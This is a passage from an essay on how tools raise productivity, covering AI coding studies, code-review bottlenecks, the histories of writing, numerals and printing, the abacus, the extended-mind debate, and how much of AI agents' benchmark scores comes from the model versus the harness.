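|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.80 | 20 | 100 |
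| 3 | 110 | 1.10 | 0 | 110 |

Measured productivity falls by 20% and then rises by 37.5%. The fall is a measurement error, because in the second year the firm also produced routines worth 20 units, which nobody counted. Much of the later rise is a measurement error too. The extra 10 units are the return on an investment of 20, just as they would be if the firm had bought a machine. Because the accounts leave the routines out of the firm's capital, their return looks like growth in total factor productivity.

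Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 would be 15.9% above the official level if the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software were counted. They had to infer the size of that investment partly from firms' share prices, which also reflect many other things.

Low output can therefore mean that a firm is reorganising, or that it hasn't started. Output figures look the same in both cases, but a firm that is reorganising is spending working hours on the redesign.

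### When one weak step spoils the product

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed. Michael Kremer named a production function after it in 1993. A product takes n steps, and the worker at step i does it properly with probability qᵢ. If any mistake ruins the product, the chance of a good one is

q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Suppose a process has ten steps that each succeed half the time. A firm buys tools that raise each step's success rate to 99%, one step at a time.

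| Steps improved | Share of products that are good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 8 | 23% |
| 9 | 46% |
| 10 | 90% |

The tenth tool adds about as much as the other nine together, though it is no better than they are.

How much a tool helps depends on which step it improves. If nine steps each go right 99% of the time and a tenth goes right 50% of the time, making the nine perfect raises the share of good products only from 46% to 50%. Raising the tenth step to 99% instead nearly doubles the share. Kremer used the same arithmetic to explain why careful workers tend to end up working together. A careful worker adds the most value where nobody else spoils the product.

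### From writing code to shipping it

Software production has steps that researchers can count. A programmer changes lines of code in one or more files and saves related changes as a "commit". She then submits a "pull request" to ask colleagues to review the changes and add them to the project. From time to time the team publishes a new version, or "release".

In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the effect of AI at each stage. They studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, comparing each adopter with a similar developer twelve months earlier, when fewer people used AI tools. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on a task independently and then submit a pull request.

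| Stage | Measured gain from autocomplete | Gain their model gives for autocomplete | Measured gain from all three generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | (starting point) | 1,630% |
| Files | 51% | 54% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 30% |

The last column adds up the three generations' effects, which the study measured on different groups of adopters, so it does not describe a typical developer.

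In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage below with human effort in a CES function. If the stage below grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the next stage grows by

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

Here θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when the stage below grows by 1%. The best fit was θ = 0.75 and ρ = −3, so σ = 0.25. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, and putting that into the formula gives 54% growth in files. Putting the resulting multiple of 1.54 back in gives 30% growth in commits, and each later row of the table repeats this step.

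The formula also puts a ceiling on growth. Even if A is infinite, the next stage grows by only 59%, and releases grow by about 9% after the remaining stages. Unlimited code would therefore increase releases hardly more than autocomplete already did. The agents' larger effect on releases must come from help with later stages, which is also Demirer and colleagues' interpretation. Kremer's function has a ceiling for a different reason. There, σ is 1 and growth is limited because no step can be better than perfect.

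These numbers are rough. Two parameters fitted to five data points don't establish a production function, and the paper calls the exercise suggestive. Developers may also start using a tool just as they become busy, which would inflate its apparent effect. Two tools without AI served as a check on this. One had no lasting effect on commits, and the other was followed by a rise of 23%, far below the 109% rise for agents working alongside the developer.

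Releasing more products doesn't always lead to more use. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not increase. The share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. Either the extra apps weren't much good or customers had no time to find them, but we can't tell which from the data.

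### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44 a month, up from 21 early in 2025. Part of that rise may have had causes other than AI. By comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, the study estimated a 1.46-fold increase from AI.

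Hardly anything changed when the target was announced. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising over the following months.

Reviewing became the bottleneck. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company responded by giving much of the work to AI reviewers.

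| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality but only weak evidence against faults that take a year to cause trouble. Dropping an inspection immediately raises the number of finished items, even if their quality falls, so some of the apparent gain from this reorganisation may reflect a loss of quality that nobody has measured yet.

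Other companies seem to be moving the same way. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organisations, people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, typically by about 8 percentage points. AI reviewers don't clearly solve the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which developers who used AI for reviewing found it no easier to keep up.

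### Or are the tools just less useful than claimed?

A simpler explanation for flat output is that the tool isn't very good. Sellers can blame any product's disappointing results on the buyer's failure to reorganise, and they can keep doing so indefinitely.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three randomised trials with 4,867 developers and found that AI autocomplete raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 6% to 46%. Even this early tool helped developers complete more tasks, so a small effect on releases needs some explanation other than the tool being no help, such as a bottleneck.

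If reorganisation were the main thing missing, gains should grow over time even when the tool stays the same. Demirer and colleagues studied autocomplete during months when its underlying model barely changed, and its effect didn't grow. The effect of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did grow among its earliest users, but mainly after a much better model arrived in November 2025. They attribute most of the growth to better models and little to learning by users.

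This is good evidence about individual programmers over 30 weeks, but weaker evidence about firms. A person working on public projects can't redesign a company's review process, and the factories took decades to reorganise. Data from the company with the doubling target don't settle the matter either, because its developers gained experience just as the models improved, and the data can't separate the two causes. When He and colleagues tested for a jump in August 2025, a month with no new model, they found one as large as those after real launches.

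At the same company, AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. This fits METR's 2025 trial, in which AI slowed developers down on mature projects. The models may have been worse at old code, or the old code may have suited an earlier way of working, like a factory laid out around a shaft.

The two explanations can both be true. *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2025) models a job as a series of steps, in which AI can do several in a row before a person checks the result. Suppose a job has three steps that each take an hour by hand, and that instructing the AI and checking its work takes one hour in total, however many steps the AI does. Using AI for a single step saves nothing. Using it for all three replaces three hours with one, but only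 if every step comes out right. If each step succeeds with probability q and the worker starts again after a failure, the expected time is 1/q³ hours.

This beats three hours only when q is above 0.69. While q rises from 0.5 to 0.69, a sensible firm doesn't use the AI and output stays flat. At 0.8, the job takes just under two hours. Someone looking back could correctly say that the tool wasn't good enough until q passed 0.69, or that the gain came from letting it do three steps without a check.

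To tell the explanations apart, a firm has to specify the reorganisation in advance and measure results for all four combinations in Milgrom and Roberts's table. It could randomly assign teams to get the tool, the new way of working, both or neither. If the tool adds little under either way of working, it is less useful than claimed. If it adds little under the old way of working but a lot under the new one, the old way of working was the obstacle.

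## What did writing, numerals and computing add to human ability?

A company can test a new tool on some of its teams within a year, but writing, numerals and printing spread over centuries, so people had time to learn new skills from them and build institutions around them. In the production function y = F(c, a, o), each technology may have changed ability (c), so that people could do something new even without it. It may have changed only their tools (a), meaning what they could do while they had it. It may also have changed organisation (o), meaning the society around them, including people who never used it.

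We can tell the first two apart by taking the technology away. People keep a learned skill, at least for a while, but they lose the reach.

### Accounts on clay

The archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat has argued since the 1970s that writing grew out of accounting. From about 8000 BC, people in the Near East kept track of goods with small clay tokens, using a different shape for each kind of good. Three jars of oil took three tokens. In the fourth millennium BC, officials began to seal the tokens inside hollow clay balls, and some first pressed the tokens into the wet surface to show what was inside. The marks made the tokens unnecessary, and flat tablets replaced the balls. Scribes later stopped repeating the mark for oil and wrote one sign for "three" and another for "oil". Other scholars accept her account of numbers more readily than her claim that particular token shapes became particular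 written signs.

A steward with a tablet can keep more accounts than he can remember, and two traders who distrust each other's memories can settle a dispute by looking at the tablet. Writing extends the steward's reach and changes how the traders deal with each other, without requiring any of them to think differently.

In 1963 the anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary historian Ian Watt claimed that literacy changed how people think. They argued, as Cole and Cole (2006) summarise in *Rethinking the Goody Myth*, that people in a society without writing forget whatever no longer matters and adjust the rest, so the past always seems to fit the present. Written records preserve the old versions, so readers can compare them and notice contradictions. Goody and Watt's main example was ancient Greece, where the alphabet made reading common.

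They hedged the claim from the start, noting that Greece also had an economic revival, a decentralised society and growing contact with the East. Another anthropologist, Kathleen Gough, pointed out that literacy had spread widely in China and India without an alphabet, and she doubted that it always made people more sceptical of authority. Goody agreed that literacy was not a sufficient cause.

In the 1930s the psychologist Alexander Luria found that literate workers on Soviet collective farms in Central Asia reasoned more abstractly than herders who couldn't read. In Senegal in the 1960s, Patricia Greenfield found that schoolchildren were better than unschooled children at sorting pictures in several ways. But the literate people in these studies had also been to school or taken up a new kind of work, so something other than literacy might explain the gap, as with the office workers who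 used computers.

### Readers who had never been to school

Researchers could study literacy separately from schooling among the Vai of Liberia. The Vai had invented a script for their own language about 150 years earlier, and they taught it to one another without schools or professional teachers. About 20 to 25% of Vai men could read and write it. Scribner and Cole questioned and tested more than 700 Vai adults. They described this work in *Literacy without Schooling* (1978) and published the full study as a book, *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981).

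They began with the sorting and reasoning tests that earlier researchers had used. People with more schooling did better, but unschooled readers of the Vai script did no better than people who couldn't read. Tests of whether readers knew more about language in general showed only small, scattered gains.

Scribner and Cole then observed how people used the script and designed tests around those uses. Vai readers sent and received between one and forty letters a month, so one test taught people a simple board game and asked them to explain it to someone who had never seen it. Readers gave much more information than non-readers, both in a dictated letter and face to face. They also nearly always began by saying what kind of game it was, just as a Vai letter begins by stating its purpose.

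The Vai script has no spaces between words and doesn't mark tone, even though tone changes a word's meaning. Readers therefore say strings of syllables aloud in different ways until they hear words. Scribner and Cole played people recordings of sentences broken into pieces and asked them to repeat the sentences.

| Task | Did knowing the Vai script help? |
|---|---|
| General tests of sorting and reasoning | No |
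| Saying what is wrong with an ungrammatical sentence | Slightly |
| Explaining a board game | Yes, by a wide margin |
| Repeating a sentence heard word by word | No |
| Repeating a sentence heard syllable by syllable | Yes, for advanced readers |

The listening test and the spoken explanation involved no reading or writing, so practice with the script had changed the person, though only in skills close to those she practised. On every task, some people who couldn't read did well. Cole and Cole's later summary adds one exception to the first row, a gain in sorting geometric figures in more than one way. Schooling had limits too, since it didn't help people break language into syllables.

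People weren't randomly assigned to learn the script, and those who learn to read may already be quicker or more curious than their neighbours. That difference would make literacy look more useful than it is. But it can't easily explain why readers did no better on the general tests, so the negative result is more secure than the positive ones.

Goody objected in 1987 that tests of individuals capture only the short-term effects of literacy. He thought larger effects build up over generations, as a society develops written devices such as lists and tables. Cole and Cole (Michael Cole had run the Vai study with Sylvia Scribner) agree that the time scale matters, but reply that a psychological test is also a cultural practice, with close historical ties to schools, so it can't measure a mind apart from its culture.

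I think Goody's objection successfully defends his claim about societies, but in making it he gives up the claim that learning to read is enough to make an individual more logical. The Vai used their script mainly for letters, accounts and lists of funeral gifts. Scribner and Cole themselves expected broader skills to develop where people use writing for many purposes.

### One multiplication in two notations

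To multiply 23 by 17 in Roman numerals, we can multiply XXIII by each symbol of XVII in turn and add up the results.

| Roman numerals | Place-value numerals |
|---|---|
| XXIII × X = CCXXX | 23 × 7 = 161 |
| XXIII × V = CXV | 23 × 10 = 230 |
| XXIII × I = XXIII | |
| XXIII × I = XXIII | |
| Total: CCCXCI | Total: 391 |

XXIII has five symbols and XVII has four, so the Roman method takes 20 small products. The place-value method takes four, one for each pair of digits. The difference grows quickly with longer numbers. Multiplying 388 (CCCLXXXVIII) by itself takes 121 products in Roman numerals and nine with place value.

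Each product is easier in Roman numerals, though, because there are only seven symbols. V times X, for example, is L. Our method requires the multiplication table up to 9 × 9, which has 36 products to memorise even without 0 and 1 and counting 3 × 7 and 7 × 3 as one. The better notation therefore saves steps only for someone who has learned the table, which makes notation and skill complements. Many people who have learned the method can also work out 23 × 17 in their heads, so part of the skill doesn't depend on paper.

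The Romans seldom calculated this way. They moved counters on a board and used numerals to write down the answer. Nordhaus (2007) notes in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* that such boards remained common in Europe until the time of Napoleon. A fair comparison would therefore be between calculating on a board and calculating on paper, and the gap would be smaller.

### Logarithm tables and human computers

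John Napier published the first table of logarithms in 1614. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, because log(ab) = log a + log b. To multiply 23 by 17, a user looks up their logarithms in a base-10 table, which gives 1.36173 and 1.23045. These add up to 2.59218, which is the logarithm of 391. The table saves no time here, but with two seven-digit numbers it replaces 49 single-digit multiplications with one addition and three look-ups.

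The user needs less skill to multiply with the table because she only has to add. Other people did the hard arithmetic when they made it, much as other agents' past conversations supplied answers to the novices in the customer-support study. If she loses the table, she multiplies no better than she did before she had it.

Somebody had to calculate those tables. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised the work like a factory. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned them into instructions, and 60 to 80 people, known as computers, did the sums. They could work by addition and subtraction alone, using a method that is easiest to see with a table of squares:

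- The squares are 1, 4, 9, 16, 25.
- The gaps between them are 3, 5, 7, 9.
- Each gap is 2 larger than the one before.

To find the next square after 25, a human computer adds 2 to 9 to get 11, then adds 11 to 25 to get 36. She doesn't need to know what a square is. Charles Babbage, the English inventor who later designed machines to do the same job, reported that nine tenths of these computers knew no arithmetic beyond adding and subtracting, and that they usually made fewer errors than people who knew more.

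De Prony's human computers produced logarithms that none of them could have worked out alone. The gain came from organisation, the third input, since they had no new abilities or machines.

### Two trillion times faster than a clerk

Nordhaus measured how much faster and cheaper calculation has become since people did it by hand. He gave hand calculation a score of 1, roughly the speed of someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. He then scored 253 devices on the same scale, using their speed and, where he could, their cost.

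Between about 1850 and 2006, computing speed rose about 2 trillion times. The amount of calculation that a dollar could buy rose 7 trillion times after inflation, and the amount that an hour's wage could buy rose 73 trillion times. Nearly all of these gains came after the Second World War. Before the war, the best machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person with a pencil.

According to a 1909 report by Burroughs, which made adding machines, a clerk who took nine minutes to add a set of numbers by hand could do it in a minute and a half with the machine. Burroughs had an interest in the result, but the report at least compared the same clerk with and without the tool.

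The gain from the abacus depended far more on the user. In a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion added 50 numbers in an average of 75 seconds, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator took 120 seconds. Nordhaus estimates that the abacus gave a champion about four and a half times the power of hand calculation, but gave someone who had just passed the lowest Japanese licensing examination an advantage of about 10%.

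The estimates in the trillions are uncertain. Nordhaus measured early machines by how fast they could add, machines of the 1950s and 1960s by formulas that also included memory, and modern ones by sets of tasks such as playing chess and modelling the weather, then linked these measures into one series. An ideal index would weight each task by its economic value, but the data for that don't exist. His index also leaves out software and networks, which make the hardware useful, and he warns of large errors in the figures before 1945.

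No economy has grown by anything like a factor of a trillion, and the wage premium for using an office computer was modest. We would expect this if people's ability to decide what to calculate caps output, as in the CES form with σ = ½. But people also put computers to less valuable uses as calculation gets cheaper, which would also keep the gains small.

### What the printing press did for cities

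Printing is a better case for measuring effects on a society, because some cities had a press decades before others. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) compares the growth of European cities that had a press by 1500 with that of cities that didn't. It measures growth by population because few income records survive, and because people moved to cities with higher wages and better opportunities.

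Between 1500 and 1600, the average city in his data grew by about 31%. Cities with presses grew about 21% more than cities without them, after he controlled for size, location and institutions. But printers wanted customers and financial backers, so they may have chosen places that would have grown anyway.

Dittmar dealt with this in two ways. First, he checked growth from 1400 to 1500, when most of the cities that adopted printing had no press yet or had only recently acquired one. These cities grew slightly faster than others in that century, but the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

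Second, he used distance from Mainz, the German city where Johannes Gutenberg set up the first press around 1450. Casting durable type required a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony, and printers kept the recipe secret. Most early printers were Germans who had learned the trade from Gutenberg's circle, and they were more likely to reach cities near Mainz. Distance from Mainz had no significant relationship with a city's growth before printing, its size in 1500 or whether it had a university. Being near Mainz therefore raised a city's chance of getting a press somewhat as a lottery would.

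Each time the distance from Mainz rose by a factor of 2.7 (one unit on a logarithmic scale), the chance of having a press fell by 6 percentage points and log growth in the next century fell by about 0.03. If distance affected growth only through printing, the 6-point drop must account for the whole 0.03, so going from no chance of a press to certainty would add 0.03/0.06, or about 0.5, to log growth. With unrounded figures, Dittmar gets 0.58, or 78% more growth.

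That estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to more than 200%. As a check, Dittmar repeated the calculation with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and found no significant effect. This is weaker support than it seems, because the check can't rule out much. Some of its estimates were implausibly large in one direction or the other, which shows that distance from those cities is a poor predictor of which places got a press.

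Most of the benefit from presses went to ports. Among port cities, those with presses grew about four times as much as the others between 1500 and 1600, although this compares just 16 cities with 29. Elsewhere the difference was small and could have been due to chance. Dittmar attributes this pattern to the hundreds of printed textbooks on commercial arithmetic and bookkeeping, which were most useful to merchants who traded by sea. If he is right, presses and harbours were complements.

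These books also changed people, since a merchant who has learned to calculate interest can still do it without the book. Dittmar mentions Thomas Platter, who began his schooling at 18, worked as a rope maker to pay for books, taught himself Hebrew and Greek, and became a schoolmaster and printer.

Some of the growth may have come from migration, at the expense of other cities. Whether a city had a press is also a crude measure of its printing. According to a later article from LSE, many cities had a single printer with a local monopoly, while others had several competing firms. The AI researcher François Chollet has used this kind of history to argue that most of what we call human intelligence lies in civilisation, not in individual brains.

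### A device that becomes a skill

Each column of a Japanese abacus stands for a digit and has four lower beads worth one each and an upper bead worth five. Children in India, China and Japan often learn to use an abacus by hand, then to calculate by moving the beads of an imagined one. Experts at this "mental abacus" can be as fast and accurate as someone with a calculator.

In *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus* (2012), Michael Frank and David Barner found that children in India who were practised at mental abacus could keep calculating with little trouble during a verbal distraction, which disrupted untrained people far more. The children appeared to store each column of the abacus as a separate picture rather than do ordinary mental arithmetic.

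But experts may be unusual people, and children who choose abacus lessons probably like arithmetic. In *Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format*, Barner, Alvarez and colleagues (2016) therefore assigned children at random. They followed 204 pupils aged five to seven for three years at a school for low-income families in Vadodara, India. Each week, half had three extra hours of abacus training and the other half had three extra hours of standard mathematics.

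The abacus group made larger gains in arithmetic. By chance it had started ahead on two of the four mathematics tests, so the researchers compared each child's progress instead of final scores. Training did not improve working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a few seconds, but children who began with better spatial working memory gained more from the training. The researchers concluded, in a passage the British Psychological Society quotes, that the technique builds on abilities children already have and helps some of them.

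A shorter trial, *A One-Year Classroom-Randomized Trial of Mental Abacus Instruction* (Barner, Athanasopoulou and colleagues, 2017), found much less benefit among first- and second-grade classes at an American public school. Abacus lessons replaced three of the five weekly mathematics periods, giving the children two hours of abacus work a week for one year, compared with three hours a week for three years in India. Many of the younger children never mastered the abacus, and neither age group did significantly better than its control group at calculation or on tests of general ability. The older children showed some signs of a better grasp of place value.

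So a well-trained child keeps a faster way of doing arithmetic when the device is gone, but doesn't gain a better memory. As among the Vai, the tool improved only the skill the person practised with it.

This complicates the production function. In any given year we can still measure a child's ability and her tools separately, by testing her with and without an abacus. But her ability that year depends on the tools she had in earlier years, so the two inputs are separate quantities that are partly products of the same history.

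### Tools that leave a skill behind

David Krakauer, a complexity scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, divides tools for thinking by what happens when people lose them. He calls the abacus, maps and place-value numerals "complementary", because their users remain better at the task without them. He calls the pocket calculator and satellite navigation "competitive", because without them their users are no better than before, and perhaps worse. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates warns that writing will have this second kind of effect, because people who rely on letters will stop using their memories.

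Krakauer uses "complementary" differently from economists. A calculator can complement an engineer's skill in the economists' sense and still leave her no better at long division.

The distinction also depends on how people use a tool and for how long. Three years of abacus use in Vadodara left a clear skill behind, but one year in America left little. A language model usually keeps no such skill, because its weights don't change while it works. It gets better at working without the tool only if its developers later train it on records of what it did with the tool.

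### Is Otto's notebook part of his mind?

Some philosophers think we draw the boundary between a person and her tools in the wrong place. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook, so he looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it.

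Their principle is that a process outside the head is thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head. They don't extend this to every tool. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, trusts it automatically and once consciously accepted what he wrote there. A book in a library doesn't meet these conditions.

The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that something can be connected to a mind without being part of it. A pencil helps a mathematician do a sum, but the pencil isn't doing mathematics. They argue that thoughts have meaning in themselves, while marks in a notebook mean something only because people have agreed on how to read them. They also point out that human memory has regularities that notebooks lack, such as a tendency to recall the first and last items in a list best. Clark replies that a system can think even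 if some of its parts have no meaning in themselves.

Whoever is right, the argument supports only the claim that memory and notebook produce output jointly. Otto reaches the museum because he remembers how to use the notebook and because of what it contains. He may beat Inga at recalling a thousand addresses, but she will beat him in the dark, when he can't read the notebook. Because their ranking changes with the task, no single index of memory and notebook works for both tasks. The notebook can also be studied separately even if it is part of Otto's mind. Doctors study what happens when patients lose part of the brain, which everyone agrees belongs to the mind.

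The conditions about constant access help show when a single number is good enough. As long as Otto always has his notebook, we can describe what he can do without saying how much is due to him and how much to the notebook.

### A crew that works out where it is

In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins argued for treating people and tools as one system. He described how the crew of a US Navy ship worked out its position near land. Two sailors measured the directions of landmarks through telescopic instruments. Another sailor wrote the directions down, and a plotter drew them as lines on a chart. The lines crossed at the ship's position. The crew repeated this every few minutes, and nobody worked out the position alone.

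Hutchins argued that such tools replace a hard problem with an easier one that needs different skills, rather than simply amplifying a navigator's ability. For example, the crew could find the ship's speed in knots by taking the number of yards it had covered in three minutes and dropping the last two digits. A ship that covers 1,500 yards is doing 15 knots. This works because a knot is one nautical mile, or about 2,000 yards, an hour, which is about 100 yards in three minutes. Someone noticed this long ago, so the sailors no longer need to divide distance by time.

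This is evidence for a strong form of joint output. Without any one of the chart, the sightings and the plotter, the crew gets no position, so there is no natural way to say what share of the position each produced. It is also evidence against a single quantity of "navigating power", because a better telescope and a better plotter improve different steps, and one can't replace the other at a fixed rate. Hutchins could explain the system only by describing what each part did.

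He also saw the main compass fail as the ship was entering harbour. The sailors then had to take readings from a less convenient compass and correct each one by hand. At first they kept changing who did which sum and in what order. After a few dozen readings they settled into an efficient division of the work that none of them had planned.

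## How much of an AI agent's score comes from the model and how much from its harness?

Hutchins could observe how a broken compass affected one crew, but he couldn't put the same crew on ten ships with ten sets of instruments. Researchers can do almost exactly that with AI by running every model in every harness on the same tasks, recording a score for each pairing, and seeing how the scores change when they swap either one. Statisticians call this a crossed experiment.

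### Every model in every harness

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses on three benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). Two models and two harnesses are enough to show how the analysis works. The models are Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The harnesses are OpenHands, which serves models from many companies, and PI, which is leaner. The table shows how many of 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 each pairing solved.

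| | OpenHands | PI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 19 | 27.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 38 | 34.5 |
| Average | 33.5 | 28.5 | 31 |

Claude's average is 3.5 tasks below the overall average of 31, and OpenHands's is 2.5 above it. If these two effects added up, Claude in OpenHands would solve 31 − 3.5 + 2.5 = 30 tasks. It solved 36, and the extra 6 are the interaction between model and harness. The other three pairings also differ from the additive prediction by 6 tasks, either above or below it.

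Squaring the effects gives 12.25 for the model, 6.25 for the harness and 36 for the interaction, a total of 54.5. So the model accounts for 22% of the variance in these four scores, the harness for 11% and the interaction for 66%.

An agent that tries the same task twice may succeed once and fail once, so careful experimenters also repeat each pairing. They can then write each run's score as

score = μ + α + β + γ + ε

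Here μ is the overall average, α the effect of the model, β the effect of the harness and γ the interaction between them. The last term, ε, is the amount by which one run differs from the average for its pairing of model and harness. Each set of effects averages to zero, so if we subtract μ, square both sides and add up all the runs, the cross terms cancel. The total variation is then the sum of four parts, due to the model, the harness, the interaction and chance. If each pairing is run only once, the variation due to chance is counted as part of the interaction.

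Running every model in every harness lets researchers separate the effects of the two, much as job changes let wage studies separate the effects of workers and firms. Here, though, the researcher chooses the pairings, and a model can be in every harness at once without carrying experience from one to the next. Because every pairing occurs, researchers can also estimate the interaction between model and harness, whereas the basic worker-firm model leaves interactions out. Good models are no more likely than bad ones to be in good harnesses, so none of the variance in scores comes from good models being paired with good harnesses more often.

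Outside the experiment, models and harnesses are often matched, because companies build harnesses for their own models. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, each in a harness from its own family and in a shared harness, with the same tools in both. Four of the five did better in the family harness. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, completed 63.0% of cases in its own harness and 57.5% in the shared one. The exception was GLM-5.2, which completed 37.7% in its own and 41.0% in the shared one. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude did best in Anthropic's Claude Code on two of the three benchmarks, but GPT-6 Astra did not do best in OpenAI's Codex on any of them.

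A model can also learn to use a particular harness, much as surgeons learn to work with a particular team. Li and colleagues cite an experiment called Polar, which trained a model while it worked inside existing harnesses. Training raised the model's score by 22.6 points in Codex but by only 0.6 points in the harness from the model's own family.

### A quarter of the variation on medical tasks

In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran each of five open-weight models in each of five harnesses. Each pairing attempted 107 medical tasks three times, for a total of 8,025 runs. Within each comparison, they kept the copy of the model, the hardware and the one-hour time limit the same.

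| Share of variance | Clinical calculations | Facts in long patient histories | Clinical data workflows | Hospital websites | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 73% | 47% | 36% | 73% | 58% |
| Harness | 5% | 25% | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| Interaction | 10% | 14% | 14% | 9% | 12% |
| Run-to-run variation | 12% | 13% | 40% | 8% | 18% |
| Harness and interaction together | 15% | 40% | 24% | 19% | 24% |

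The harness mattered most for patient histories, which span 70 to 100 consultations and are too long for a model to read at once. The answer may lie dozens of consultations back, so a lot depends on how the harness helps the model search and what it keeps in the model's context. On the data workflows, even the best pairing of model and harness succeeded only 10% of the time, and luck explained more of the variance than the model did.

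Harnesses contributed largely by getting an answer delivered at all. For calculations and patient histories, Wang and colleagues measured how often each harness produced an answer and how good the answers were on questions that every harness answered. In eight of ten cases, scores on those shared questions differed between harnesses by only 2 to 6 points, while the share of runs with an answer differed by as much as 54 points. One model in a harness called ZeroClaw ran out of time on 50 of 96 calculation runs. A reminder to submit the answer file raised the same model's score on patient histories from 42% to 51%.

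No harness was best for every model or every kind of task. The best harness's lead over the second best was also small. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task type, the choice of tasks could explain the lead.

### Testing a harness one part at a time

Comparing whole harnesses doesn't show which parts matter. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model little more than a command line, and adds parts one at a time. It tests each version on ProgramBench, where an agent has to write a whole program that behaves like an existing one.

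| Part added | Change for Qwen3.7-Max (points) | Change for DeepSeek-V4-Pro (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for finding, reading and editing files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Helper agents designed for this task | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Compression of old messages | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All parts together | +7.37 | +6.21 |

The full version also included task lists and written guidance for the model to look up, which each helped a little, and general-purpose helper agents, which lowered scores when added alone. For Qwen, the separate gains from the file tools and the task-specific helpers sum to 10.48 points, more than the gain from using all the parts at once. The gain from each part therefore depends on which other parts are present, so dividing credit among them requires a convention such as the Shapley value.

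Compression saved money because it cut the text sent to the models by 54% and 77%, but it probably also discarded requirements the models needed later. In contrast, Wang and colleagues found that summaries helped in their own harness. When they switched summaries off, a smaller Qwen model's success rate on hospital websites fell by 39 points, because the history outgrew the space available in 67 of 72 runs. Summaries help when the agent would otherwise have to stop, but they are harmful when the full history would have fitted and its details matter.

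Whether a better harness helps weak or strong models more also depends on the task. On SWE-bench Pro, where agents repair existing software, Hu and colleagues found that OpenCode, a full-featured harness, beat mini-SWE-agent by 6 points with the weakest Qwen model but by only 2.7 with the strongest, so the harness partly substituted for model ability. They suggest that newer models may have had more training on repair tasks and therefore need less help with them. On ProgramBench and another open-ended benchmark, only the stronger models could reliably use OpenCode's extra features, so harness and ability were complements.

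### Why the studies report such different shares

Hu and colleagues compare scores from a public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, an older set of software repair tasks. The best and worst harnesses differed by 19.4 points when running the same model, while the best and worst Claude models differed by 22.8 points in the same harness. On these figures, the harness matters nearly as much as the model.

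Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) seem to have found almost no effect from the harness in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 software repairs. The task explained 31.7% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.65%, the harness 0.29%, and their interaction 0.36%. The other 65% was variation among runs on the same task that the average effects of model and harness could not explain.

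**The unit of variance.** These percentages describe single attempts, and whether one attempt succeeds depends mostly on the task and on luck. The medical study first averaged over all the tasks of one type. If we average Dan and colleagues' results over tasks in the same way, only the variance due to model, harness and interaction remains, which is 3.30% of the original total. The model accounts for 80% of that, the harness for 9% and the interaction for 11%. Harness and interaction together make up 20%, close to the 24% in the medical study. Each pairing attempted each task only once, so some of the measured interaction is chance.

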